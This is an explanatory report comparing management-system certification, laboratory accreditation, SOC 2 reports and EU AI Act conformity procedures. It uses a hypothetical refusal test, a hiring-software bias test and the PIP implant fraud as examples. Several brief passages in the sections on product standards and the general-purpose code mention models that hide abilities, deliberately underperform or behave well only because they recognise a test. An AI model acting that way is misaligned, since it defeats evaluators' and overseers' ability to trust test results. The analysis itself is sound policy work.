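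Bureau Veritas' *How to Promote Your Certification* shows how one large certifier applies these rules. Its clients may put a management-system mark on vehicles, buildings and transport boxes, but not on products or retail packaging. Clients with a product certificate may put their mark on the product. For AI, ISO/IEC also require the certificate to state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services.

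A language model has no packaging, so the rule is harder to apply. The nearest equivalents are the chat window, the web page that advertises the model and the report on its tests. Bureau Veritas lets clients show the mark on a web page about a product, sometimes with an explanatory statement that must stay beside the mark on small screens. An ISO/IEC 42001 mark beside the words "no harmful answers" could easily mislead a reader, even with an explanatory statement.

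Similar misunderstandings are common in other fields. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000* warns that a food-safety certificate does not mean a company's products are certified or will never need to be recalled. ILAC (2005), then the international association of laboratory accreditation bodies, wrote to its members about customers who kept asking laboratories for ISO 9001 certificates when they really wanted accreditation.

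### What accreditation requires of a laboratory

A laboratory with an ISO 9001 certificate has shown that it manages its work in an orderly way. To be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, it must also show technical competence in the particular tests it offers. The difference matters most when a laboratory invents its own test, as AI testers often do.

OLAS's *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019), from Luxembourg's accreditation body, says that a laboratory using a standard method as intended must verify that it can perform the method properly. If the laboratory develops its own method, changes a standard one or uses one outside its intended scope, it must also validate the method, which means showing that it suits the intended use. It must validate the method again after any change that affects the original validation.

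This duty goes beyond fidelity. A laboratory could send all 3,000 requests exactly as planned and still break the rule if it had never studied the grader's errors. ISO/IEC 17025 lists six techniques for validation, which a laboratory can use alone or together. All have plausible equivalents for the refusal test:

| Technique | Equivalent for the 3,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Measure reference materials with known values | Test a model known to be dangerous; grade answers that experts have already judged |
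| Assess the factors that influence the result | Check the effects of language, answer length and the grader's version |
| Vary controlled conditions, such as an incubator's temperature | Reword the requests and change the amount of randomness |
| Compare results with another validated method | Compare the AI grader with a panel of experts whose accuracy is known |
| Compare results between laboratories | Have two laboratories test the same model separately |
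| Estimate the uncertainty of the result | Combine the grader's error rate with the uncertainty from a limited sample |

For tests with yes-or-no results, OLAS expects a laboratory that validates its own method to establish the detection limit and the specificity. In the refusal test, the detection limit would be the smallest amount of usable help that the grader reliably detects. A grader that counts apologies as refusals should fail this check. Specificity would mean that the grader responds to harmful content rather than to something else, such as an alarming word. OLAS grants accreditation only if the laboratory has finished the validation by the audit.

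The laboratory has to validate a method only as far as the intended use requires, so the amount of evidence it needs depends on how it describes that use. A method for measuring "refusal of plain requests in English" needs less evidence than one for measuring "resistance to misuse". A developer could order the narrower test and advertise the result as if it came from the broader one.

Standardisation could also reduce the scrutiny a test receives. European Accreditation's *Question on Validation / Verification of methods* discusses why the definition of a standard method matters, since laboratories only have to verify these methods. If a poor refusal test became a standard method, each laboratory would only have to show that it could run the test properly. The people who wrote the standard would need to have validated the test first.

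### Accountants' reports on controls

Many companies that buy online services ask for a SOC 2 report, a type of report devised by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines the controls that the service provider uses to prevent or catch mistakes and abuse. The examination always covers security, and the provider chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Unlike an agreed-upon procedures report, a SOC 2 report gives the firm's opinion, so it counts as assurance in the strict accounting sense.

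Suppose a developer's rules say that nobody may change an evaluation log without a second person's approval. A type 1 report could support the conclusion that this control was in place on 30 June and suitable for preventing secret changes. For a type 2 report covering January to June, the accountants would also test whether staff followed the rule. They might examine 25 changes to the logs. If staff had skipped approval for 4% of all changes, a random sample of 25 would contain no violations 36% of the time.

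A type 2 report is useful evidence of fidelity because it covers months of work instead of a single run. Processing integrity is the most relevant category for an evaluation pipeline, since it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. But the criteria don't limit how many harmful answers a model may give, and the accountants could find every control effective even if the developer's grader misses half of those answers.

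NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) recommends a broader audit of AI systems. Auditors would check whether processes, controls and performance are as claimed, but also whether the system suits its actual use and whether the developer has reduced the risks enough. NTIA notes that such audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. It considers disclosure of auditors' scope and methods critical where no agreed standards exist.

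### Product certificates and the EU's menu

Product certification usually also includes some process assurance. ISO/IEC (2004), a guide to one such system, describes a certifier that tests samples of the product, assesses the manufacturer's quality system, and later tests more samples from the factory or the open market. The product must pass its tests regardless of how good the manufacturer's paperwork is.

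EU law offers several ways to combine the two kinds of evidence. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) sets out procedures, called modules, from which lawmakers choose when they write rules for a type of product. Many modules involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments required by EU law. The table is based on the European Commission's *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009).

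| Basis | Modules | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control | A, A1, A2 | The manufacturer checks its own design and production. A1 adds supervised tests on every product, and A2 adds product checks at random intervals. |
| Type examination | B | A notified body examines the design, using documents, a specimen or both. Another module must cover production. |
| Internal control after type examination | C, C1, C2 | The manufacturer checks that its products match the approved type. C1 and C2 add the same kinds of checks as A1 and A2. |
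| Quality assurance of production | D, D1 | A notified body assesses the quality system for manufacturing and final inspection. D follows B, while D1 stands alone. |
| Quality assurance of final inspection | E, E1 | A notified body assesses the quality system for final inspection and testing only. E follows B, while E1 stands alone. |
| Product verification | F, F1 | A notified body tests every product or a statistical sample. F follows B, while F1 stands alone. |
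| Unit verification | G | A notified body examines and tests each individual product. |
| Full quality assurance | H, H1 | A notified body assesses the quality system for design, production and testing. H1 adds an examination of the product's design. |

The Commission treats these procedures as legally equivalent but technically different. After any complete procedure, the manufacturer declares on its own responsibility that its product meets the law and puts a conformity marking on it. If a notified body took part in checking production, its identification number follows the marking. A buyer can't tell from the number alone whether that body tested the product or approved a quality system, and has to consult the declaration to find out.

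A manufacturer may be able to use its own accredited testing body instead of a notified body for the extra tests in A1, A2, C1 and C2. The Commission's reason is that manufacturers sometimes know more about testing their products than outsiders do. This is also true of leading AI developers. The in-house body must be independent of the manufacturer's commercial, design and production departments, and lawmakers can still require an outside body.

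A good design procedure can still produce a bad design, so full quality assurance (module H) can be combined with design examination (module H1). Under H, the notified body assesses the system the manufacturer uses to design its products. Under H1, it also examines a particular product's specifications and the evidence that they are adequate, then issues a certificate for that design. The Commission says that combining H with a separate type examination would mean evaluating the design twice. The evidence examined under H1 can include results from the manufacturer's own laboratory, so H1 does not guarantee independent tests. It also offers limited protection against a manufacturer that secretly departs from the approved design, as the French company PIP did with its breast implants.

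Medical software provides an argument for relying on process. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, says that notified bodies used to expect full quality assurance from makers of medical software because software can't be tested exhaustively. The rules no longer require it, but according to the report, no maker is known to have chosen modules B, D or F instead. The impossibility of exhaustive testing means that testing alone is not enough, but it doesn't follow that a good process is enough.

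The AI Act takes its own procedures from this menu, which was designed largely for factories. Checking production makes sense for pressure valves, because two from the same line may differ, but copies of a model are identical, and comparing hashes can confirm this. Modules D and E would therefore add little, and most of the work would be in examining the design and deciding how to handle updates. Module G may fit better than it first appears, because the Commission recommends it for complicated products made in very small numbers, such as turbines, and a leading developer releases only a few major models a year.

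### The 3,000 requests under each certificate

The developer could hold all of these documents when it publishes its count of zero harmful answers, and each would support a different conclusion.

| Document | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The developer has a working system for managing AI risks, which should cover how it plans and reviews tests | Whether the auditors looked at this test, and whether it was any good |
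| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | A competent laboratory ran the test and knew the method's errors, if its accreditation covers this method | Hazards outside the test, behaviour in use and the acceptable level of risk |
| SOC 2 type 1 report | The developer had suitable controls over its records on one date | Whether staff followed them during the test |
| SOC 2 type 2 report | Those controls worked during a period that included the test | Whether the test could detect danger |
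| Product certificate | The model met a stated requirement, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers | Everything the requirement does not cover |

If a buyer could have only one of the documents available today, the most useful would be laboratory accreditation for this particular method, because only accreditation requires somebody to show that the test suits its purpose. The type 2 report would be better if the buyer already trusted the test but suspected the developer of altering the records. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is better evidence of how the developer is likely to handle its next model than of whether this one is safe.

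The documents also cover different organisations. An accredited laboratory's accreditation does not extend to tests that the developer runs itself. If a bank builds a loan adviser on the model, the developer's management system certificate does not cover the bank. A reader should check the name and scope on each document. For ISO/IEC 42001, the reader should also check the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation has adopted.

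A product certificate would be the most direct evidence about the model, but it needs a standard that sets requirements for the model itself. Certifiers lack an agreed set of requirements for a general-purpose model and ways to test whether a model meets them. They do have procedures for issuing certificates. CEN and CENELEC identify ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. ISO/IEC add that a product certifier can use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks.

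### What a product standard would need

A product standard would first have to define the product to include the filters, standing instructions and tools as well as the weights. If every change ended the certificate, the developer might need a new one each week. Allowing minor changes would require evidence about which changes are minor, and even a small adjustment to a filter could let through requests that the tested version blocked.

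The standard would also need a list of uses and hazards. A baby walker has one purpose, and its designers can learn from past accidents, such as falls down stairs. People use a general-purpose model for homework, medical questions and programming, and new uses appear after release. A standard could instead cover one hazard at a time, starting with fraud or weapons, but a certificate that covered only fraud would not provide evidence about the risks from weapons.

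For each hazard, somebody would have to choose an acceptable limit and a test strict enough to enforce it. Suppose the limit is one harmful answer in 10,000 requests. With a perfect grader and independent requests, 30,000 answers with none harmful would show with 95% confidence that the model is within the limit. But a model that gives one harmful answer in 100,000 requests would fail this test 26% of the time. A test of 47,400 requests could allow one harmful answer with the same confidence, and the same model would fail it only 8% of the time.

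The test requests would have to stay secret, but laboratories would still need enough information to run the test the same way. The standard might include the rules for writing requests, with the requests themselves kept in a protected bank. Laboratories would also need reference models with known weaknesses to check their methods. A reference model for weapons tests would itself be dangerous, and few laboratories could keep one safely.

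Finally, the certifier would have to test the model again after release. It could open ordinary accounts and send requests to the live service without telling the developer, much as other certifiers test products taken from the open market. The developer's safeguards might suspend those accounts after a few requests about weapons. The standard would have to specify whether a suspension counts as a successful defence, since a real attacker could open another account.

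No standard could yet rule out that a model is hiding an ability or behaving well only because it suspects a test. An early standard could still be useful if its certificates made modest claims, for example that a named version of the model, used through an ordinary account, gave usable help with fraud in fewer than one in 10,000 plain requests in English.

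## Quality systems and standards in the EU AI Act

Unlike a management-system standard, the EU AI Act sets requirements for AI systems themselves. It also requires each provider to have a quality system. A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Both sets of requirements use broad terms such as "appropriate", and European standards are supposed to make them concrete. The standards bodies finished the quality-system standard first.

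The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that are already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants or scoring credit. A public chat assistant like the one that received the 3,000 harmful requests normally falls into neither group, although the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model behind it.

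### Requirements for the system and for the provider

Articles 9 to 15 apply to the system. A provider can have a measure in place for every article and still leave a dangerous gap, as the right-hand column shows.

| Article | Requirement | A possible gap behind complete paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | A threshold so loose that almost any result passes |
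| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | Too few people from one group to detect bias |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market | A complete record of a poor test |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Logs that nobody reads |
| 13 | Give users instructions that include the system's accuracy and limits | An average that hides bad results for one group |
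| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | A reviewer with ten seconds for each case |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | A measure of accuracy that ignores the most harmful errors |

None of these articles contains a numerical limit. Article 9 requires measures that bring the remaining risk down to a level "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment first. Some also concern process, since Article 9 requires a risk management procedure and Article 11 requires documents. But each duty applies to a particular system, so an assessor has to decide whether that system's data and accuracy are good enough.

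Article 17 applies to the provider's organisation. *Article 17*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists 13 elements of the quality system. They include a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for design and data management, the risk management system from Article 9, monitoring after release, incident reporting, and a statement of who is responsible for what. If harmonised standards don't cover all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, the provider must also say how it will meet the rest.

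The element on testing requires procedures for examining, testing and validating the system before, during and after development, and a set frequency for each. A provider could satisfy that wording by running a poor test every month. However, Article 17 begins by requiring a quality system that "ensures compliance with this Regulation". On a strict reading, a provider whose quality system lets unlawful products through also breaches Article 17. An auditor has to examine the products under this reading, but only the procedures under a looser one.

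### Which systems an outsider checks

A high-risk system must be assessed for conformity with the Act before it goes on the market. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43* sets out who assesses each kind of system. The last row of the table includes changes made in July 2026.

| System | Procedure | Outside check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition, if the provider has applied harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15 | The provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only under Annex VII |
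| Biometrics, if those standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | Annex VII | Yes, by a notified body |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes | Annex VI | No |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | The product's existing procedure, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the law for that product |

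*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify that its quality system meets Article 17. The provider must also examine its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and verify that the design process and the plans for monitoring after release match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, much as a manufacturer does under module A of the EU's general conformity assessment procedures. Only the examination of the documentation addresses whether the AI system is good enough, and the people who carry it out work for the provider.

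Providers in seven of the eight areas in Annex III use internal control, so no outsider has to check a tool that ranks job applicants or marks exams before people start using it. The Commission can move these areas to the Annex VII procedure, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the assessments.

A notified body under Annex VII does much more. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Annex VII*, the assessment can go through these steps:

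1. The body assesses the provider's quality system against Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation for the particular system. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the data used for training, validation and testing.
3. It may require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out more tests.
4. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.
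5. If all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient, the body can make a reasoned request for access to the model and its parameters.
6. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data broke the rules, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

The notified body then audits the quality system periodically and may retest certified systems. The provider must tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether those changes need a new assessment.

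This combination of a quality-system audit and an examination of one design resembles module H1. The combination provides better safety evidence than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because step 4 gives the notified body a duty to test the model, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier does not have. But the duty applies only if the notified body is dissatisfied, and a body without a statistician may accept a weak bias test because the report is clear and well organised.

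A provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A standard for quality systems doesn't meet this condition, so these providers will need a notified body until there are standards for the system itself. Providers that follow those standards will then be able to avoid outside scrutiny, so better standards could lead to fewer independent checks.

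### What changed in July 2026

Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers mainly cited late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect.

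A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore spend years using a hiring tool, first sold in November 2027, that nobody has assessed under Article 43.

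The regulation also strengthened one check, the assessment of AI in products that remain under the Act's full rules. This assessment must now cover the quality system as well as Articles 9 to 15, and the periodic audits in Annex VII also apply. Previously, the Act applied only some of the rules on examining documentation and running tests to these products. A manufacturer can still avoid assessment by a notified body if the relevant product law allows this and the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's specifications, covering all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Machinery is no longer in this group, and the Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

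### Presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. It has no special legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. After that, authorities must presume that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

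An authority can test an AI system and show that it breaks the law even if the manufacturer relied on cited standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described such manufacturers as "automatically deemed compliant", which goes too far if it suggests that authorities can't challenge their compliance. Under Article 82, an authority can even demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

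*Article 40*, as reproduced on the independent website artificialintelligenceact.eu, also limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. Meeting a cybersecurity standard, for example, would not help a provider accused of using biased data.

Read literally, Article 40(1) gives a provider no presumption that its quality system meets Article 17, even if it fully follows a cited standard. The presumption covers the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15) and the duties of general-purpose model providers, but Article 17 is in Section 3. In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission likewise tied the presumption to Articles 9 to 15.

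The July 2026 regulation left Article 40(1) unchanged but added a paragraph to Article 40(2) requiring the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. The new paragraph mentions a presumption of conformity with both Section 2 and Section 3, so lawmakers evidently assumed that a standard could create a presumption for Article 17. A court might well accept that, though amending Article 40(1) would have been simpler. A provider that expects a legal challenge should keep evidence both that its quality system follows the standard and that the system works.

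If suitable standards don't appear, the Commission can write common specifications itself. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 41* gives systems that meet them the same presumption of conformity, again only for the requirements the specifications cover.

### The standard for quality systems

EN 18286:2026 is the standard written for Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard to support the Act. It covers how organisations in any industry that provide AI systems should define, run and maintain their quality systems.

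Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that the Official Journal cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report from the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard sent out for comment in October 2025, defines "quality" as characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements. It notes that this differs from ISO 9001, where customers' expectations also count. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that satisfies the Act would be high-quality even if employers found it useless.

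The draft has a clause on verification and validation, and others on data, changes to a system, monitoring after release and serious incidents. It uses "verification" much as NIST does, to mean confirming that a system meets specified requirements. Validation also requires confirming that those requirements are adequate for the system's intended purpose. By these definitions, a provider that shows its hiring tool passed a required bias test has verified that the tool meets that requirement. To validate the tool, the provider would also have to show that passing the test is an adequate requirement for screening real applicants.

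This demanding idea addresses the main weakness of checks on process, but its effect depends on who decides that a requirement is adequate. The draft lets providers set their own quality objectives, provided these are measurable and help them comply consistently with the law. An assessor with the right skills could use the definition of validation to reject a weak test, but one without them could accept the provider's written claim that the test is adequate.

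Annex ZA of a harmonised standard lists the parts of the law the standard is meant to cover. For EN 18286, that is Article 17. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an article about the draft, Adam Leon Smith hoped the standard would give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 and referred readers to Annex ZA. The annex's title in the draft is awkward because it refers to the Act's "essential requirements", which the draft defines as those in Section 2, and Article 17 is not in that section.

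EN 18286 has been advertised less carefully. BSI (2026), the British standards body, called it "the Article 17 map" in a webinar. But in a press release that month, before the Official Journal had cited the standard, BSI promised "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". A buyer could take this to mean that a provider certified to EN 18286 sells systems that meet the whole Act, including the rules on bias and accuracy, but the standard does not support that conclusion.

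EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 mainly in what it makes compulsory. BSI compared the two with ISO 9001:

| Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 offers | ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Design checks and validation for each AI system | General rules for making products | Requirements for processes, with controls the organisation can select |
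| Procedures for managing data | Nothing specific | Controls the organisation can select |
| Monitoring of systems after release | Nothing specific | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Smith reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises much of the Act, indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of the work, and the draft of EN 18286 has an annex that maps the clauses of the two standards to each other. EN 18286 focuses more on the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does because it requires validation for each system, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any of them.

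### The standards still missing

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, thought the standards should contain. The Centre wanted them to address risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas much existing international work deals with risks to an organisation's own objectives. It also wanted them to cover particular AI systems throughout their lives, and to be precise enough for someone to check whether a provider has complied. For accuracy, they should give providers rules for choosing the right metrics, not just a list of possible ones.

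The standards work began with quality systems, an easier part because they have had standards for decades. Much of EN 18286 adapts familiar material to new legal duties. When it came out in July 2026, there were still no finished European standards for risk management, accuracy or robustness, which will set out what a good test looks like. Without them, a provider can show that it has a procedure for setting accuracy thresholds, but has little official guidance on where to set them.

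The draft of EN 18286 borrows one definition from the planned risk standard, prEN 18228, and this definition suggests how prEN 18228 might deal with fundamental rights. The draft mentions several ways to verify that a provider has controlled risks to these rights: consulting people the system could affect, testing in real conditions, review by independent experts from several fields, and consulting public bodies that protect rights. These would be much better evidence than a signed checklist. But the draft lists them only as things that verification "can include", so a provider could choose the cheapest.

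Robustness would be hard to standardise even with more time. A rule can require a provider to test a medical image classifier on blurred pictures and on pictures from a different scanner, but it can't list every way images will vary in a hospital. A standard could still require the provider to state which variations it tested, how far accuracy fell, and which likely variations it left out. A hospital with an untested scanner would then know to run its own trial.

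### Who should decide what risk is acceptable

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, which are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, while civil society groups have few resources and less influence. The European Parliament can't veto a harmonised standard. The paper discusses the Commission's original proposal, but the final Act kept its reliance on standards.

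Later critics have focused on who takes part in making the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. The dispute continued in November 2026, when the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how the standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

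The Commission defends its reliance on standards bodies by saying that it keeps control, since it writes the request, reviews the finished standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. It can also adopt common specifications if the standards bodies neglect fundamental rights. There is also a strong practical case for using standards bodies, because officials and members of parliament are unlikely to know how to measure the robustness of an image classifier. The Commission's controls work best against obvious gaps. A reviewer will notice if a standard on bias ignores disability, but may not notice if the sample size it recommends is too small to detect discrimination against disabled people.

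Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) suggest a different division of labour in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*. Standards would require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and the people closest to a system's use would rely on that information to make the difficult ethical choices. For a hiring tool, a standard might require reporting of the shortlisting rate for each group, with its uncertainty, but would not set a limit on how much the rates may differ.

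This is the better use of engineers' expertise. Engineers can use statistics to work out how many applicants a test needs to detect a six-point difference in shortlisting rates, and others can check their answer. But a committee of engineers has no special authority to decide whether a remaining one-point difference is acceptable, because that is a question about discrimination. If neither the standard nor lawmakers set a limit, the provider sets it under Article 9. Critics who want to keep such decisions away from the standards bodies therefore need to say which public body should make them.

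### The code for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have a different set of rules. The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. In one respect it is more demanding than the high-risk rules, because it directly addresses the quality of evaluations. Developers that sign it commit to three properties:

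| Property | Meaning | How the 3,000-request test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result reflects the model's behaviour in the test, not a flaw in the method | The grader counts apologies as refusals |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | The model refuses because it recognises a test |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | The developer didn't record the settings |

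Reproducibility is the easiest for an outsider to check but provides the least information about safety. External validity is the hardest to check. The code also calls for developers to draw out a model's full abilities and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Because evaluation awareness is hard to rule out, a developer can commit to external validity in good faith and still be unable to demonstrate it.

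The developer checks its own evaluations first. The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer describes its evaluations and their results in a report to the AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by demanding information, running its own evaluations and imposing fines. No notified body takes part and nobody issues a certificate.

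The code also requires companies to divide four tasks between named people or teams: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines this requirement. The last task is process assurance, since directors can use it to find out whether staff followed the company's safety framework.

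Following the code carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard. The July 2026 regulation states that codes of practice don't grant a presumption of conformity, although developers can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance. This is sensible while the science is unsettled, because the AI Office can question a developer's evidence of external validity without first overcoming that presumption.

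### A hiring system with a weak bias test

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and picks a shortlist. The software is high-risk because Annex III lists employment as one of its areas. The company's quality system follows EN 18286 and requires a bias test before every release. Staff run the test on 2,000 past applications, write a clear report and get it signed.

Only 60 of those applications come from members of one ethnic minority. The software shortlists 20% of other applicants, so with equal treatment it should pick about 12 of the 60. The company raises an alarm only if the number shortlisted is so low that it would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. With 60 applicants, that means six or fewer.

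In fact, the software shortlists only 14% of equally qualified applicants from this group. At that rate, it would pick six or fewer out of 60 about 25% of the time, so the test would miss the discrimination in about three runs out of four. With 600 applicants from the group, the same kind of test would detect it about 99% of the time. If 20,000 members of the group apply through the software each year, about 1,200 are left off a shortlist they should have been on.

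The company can't simply blame privacy law for the small sample. Article 4a, added in July 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias when other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. Providers must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

The company's examination for bias was probably inadequate under Article 10, in which case the weak test breaks the law. It is harder to say who would notice the violation.

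| Check | Who makes it | Chance of exposing the weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the quality system | A certifier, if the company hires one | Low, unless the auditor picks this report and knows statistics |
| Internal control under Annex VI | The company | Depends on whether the reviewer asks about sample size |
| Instructions for use | Employers | Possible if the company reports the number of applicants in each group |
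| Monitoring after release | The company | Good if it collects results for each group |
| Investigation by an authority | A national authority or the AI Office | Good, once something prompts it to look |
| Request from an equality body | The equality body, through the supervising authority | Good, if it suspects discrimination |

Nobody outside the company has to see the report before release. The internal reviewer might catch the problem, and a well-designed quality system would send the report to someone who didn't write it. But if the procedures require only "a bias test with no significant difference between groups", a reviewer who followed them perfectly would see that the software had passed and approve it.

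After release, a few large employers might receive 600 applications from the group within months, enough to make the difference hard to miss. The Act requires the company to monitor its system, but it can compare shortlisting rates by ethnicity only if somebody records ethnicity. Rejected applicants are poorly placed to complain because each sees only their own rejection.

An investigating authority can read the technical documentation, which should include the signed test report and the figure of 60. If the documents don't settle the matter, an equality body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the software. The July 2026 regulation requires equality bodies to request documents through the supervising authority, which must respond without undue delay. That authority is usually national, but the AI Office takes over if the company, or another in the same group, also developed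 the general-purpose model inside the software.

The EN 18286 certificate wouldn't protect the company much at this stage. The standard doesn't cover Article 10, so the authority wouldn't have to overcome any presumption that the bias test was adequate. This could change when the Official Journal cites a standard on bias. If that standard set no minimum sample, the company might meet it with a sample of 60 applicants and gain a presumption that it had examined its data properly. The authority could still win, but it would first have to show a problem by testing the software on more applications.

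Without harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15, the provider of a face-recognition system would have needed a check by a notified body, which could have demanded a larger test before release. The provider of the hiring software can face the same demand only after somebody has reason to suspect the software.

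## What certified processes achieved in medicine, aviation and pollution control

Notified bodies were checking medical devices long before the AI Act added face-recognition systems to their work. In the best-known failure, a French company passed its audits for years while filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Process evidence has a much better record in aviation. Research on pollution audits helps explain why only some auditors report what they find.

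### An implant maker with a certified quality system

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in the south of France. Under an EU directive of 1993, it could choose its own notified body, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the implants' design and certified it in March 2004.

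The approved design used a medical gel from the American company Nusil, but PIP had been using its own unapproved gel since October 2002. TÜV therefore certified a design that the factory had already stopped using. The procedure was close to module H1.

TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). In that time it never inspected business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, counted 13 checks up to January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules.

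PIP deleted records of its unapproved gel purchases from its database, and its staff hid the gel when they knew an audit was coming. The auditors read manufacturing instructions and batch records that described the approved product. TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the final products.

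The French health products agency, AFSSAPS, had inspected PIP in June 2001 and found many discrepancies. It accepted the company's answers, got good results from tests on samples, and did not inspect again for almost nine years. AFSSAPS's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020) records eight incident reports from health professionals in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. One surgeon wrote repeatedly and got no reply. Until 2009, PIP's rupture rate looked similar to other manufacturers' in the reports available at the time.

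Two inspectors went to PIP in March 2010. The agency still warned the company first, because it wanted to understand the ruptures and did not suspect fraud. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported the inspectors' testimony at the later trial. They had a photograph of drums of undeclared silicone oil, but the production rooms looked normal on the first day. On the second day, at another site, they saw containers through the fence labelled with a material they didn't recognise, but the labels were gone by the time they had walked round to the containers.

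The inspectors eventually found labels for Silop, an industrial silicone oil. PIP's managers told them it had gone into about a thousand samples. The inspectors estimated the quantity at nine tonnes, which would have meant nine kilograms per implant.

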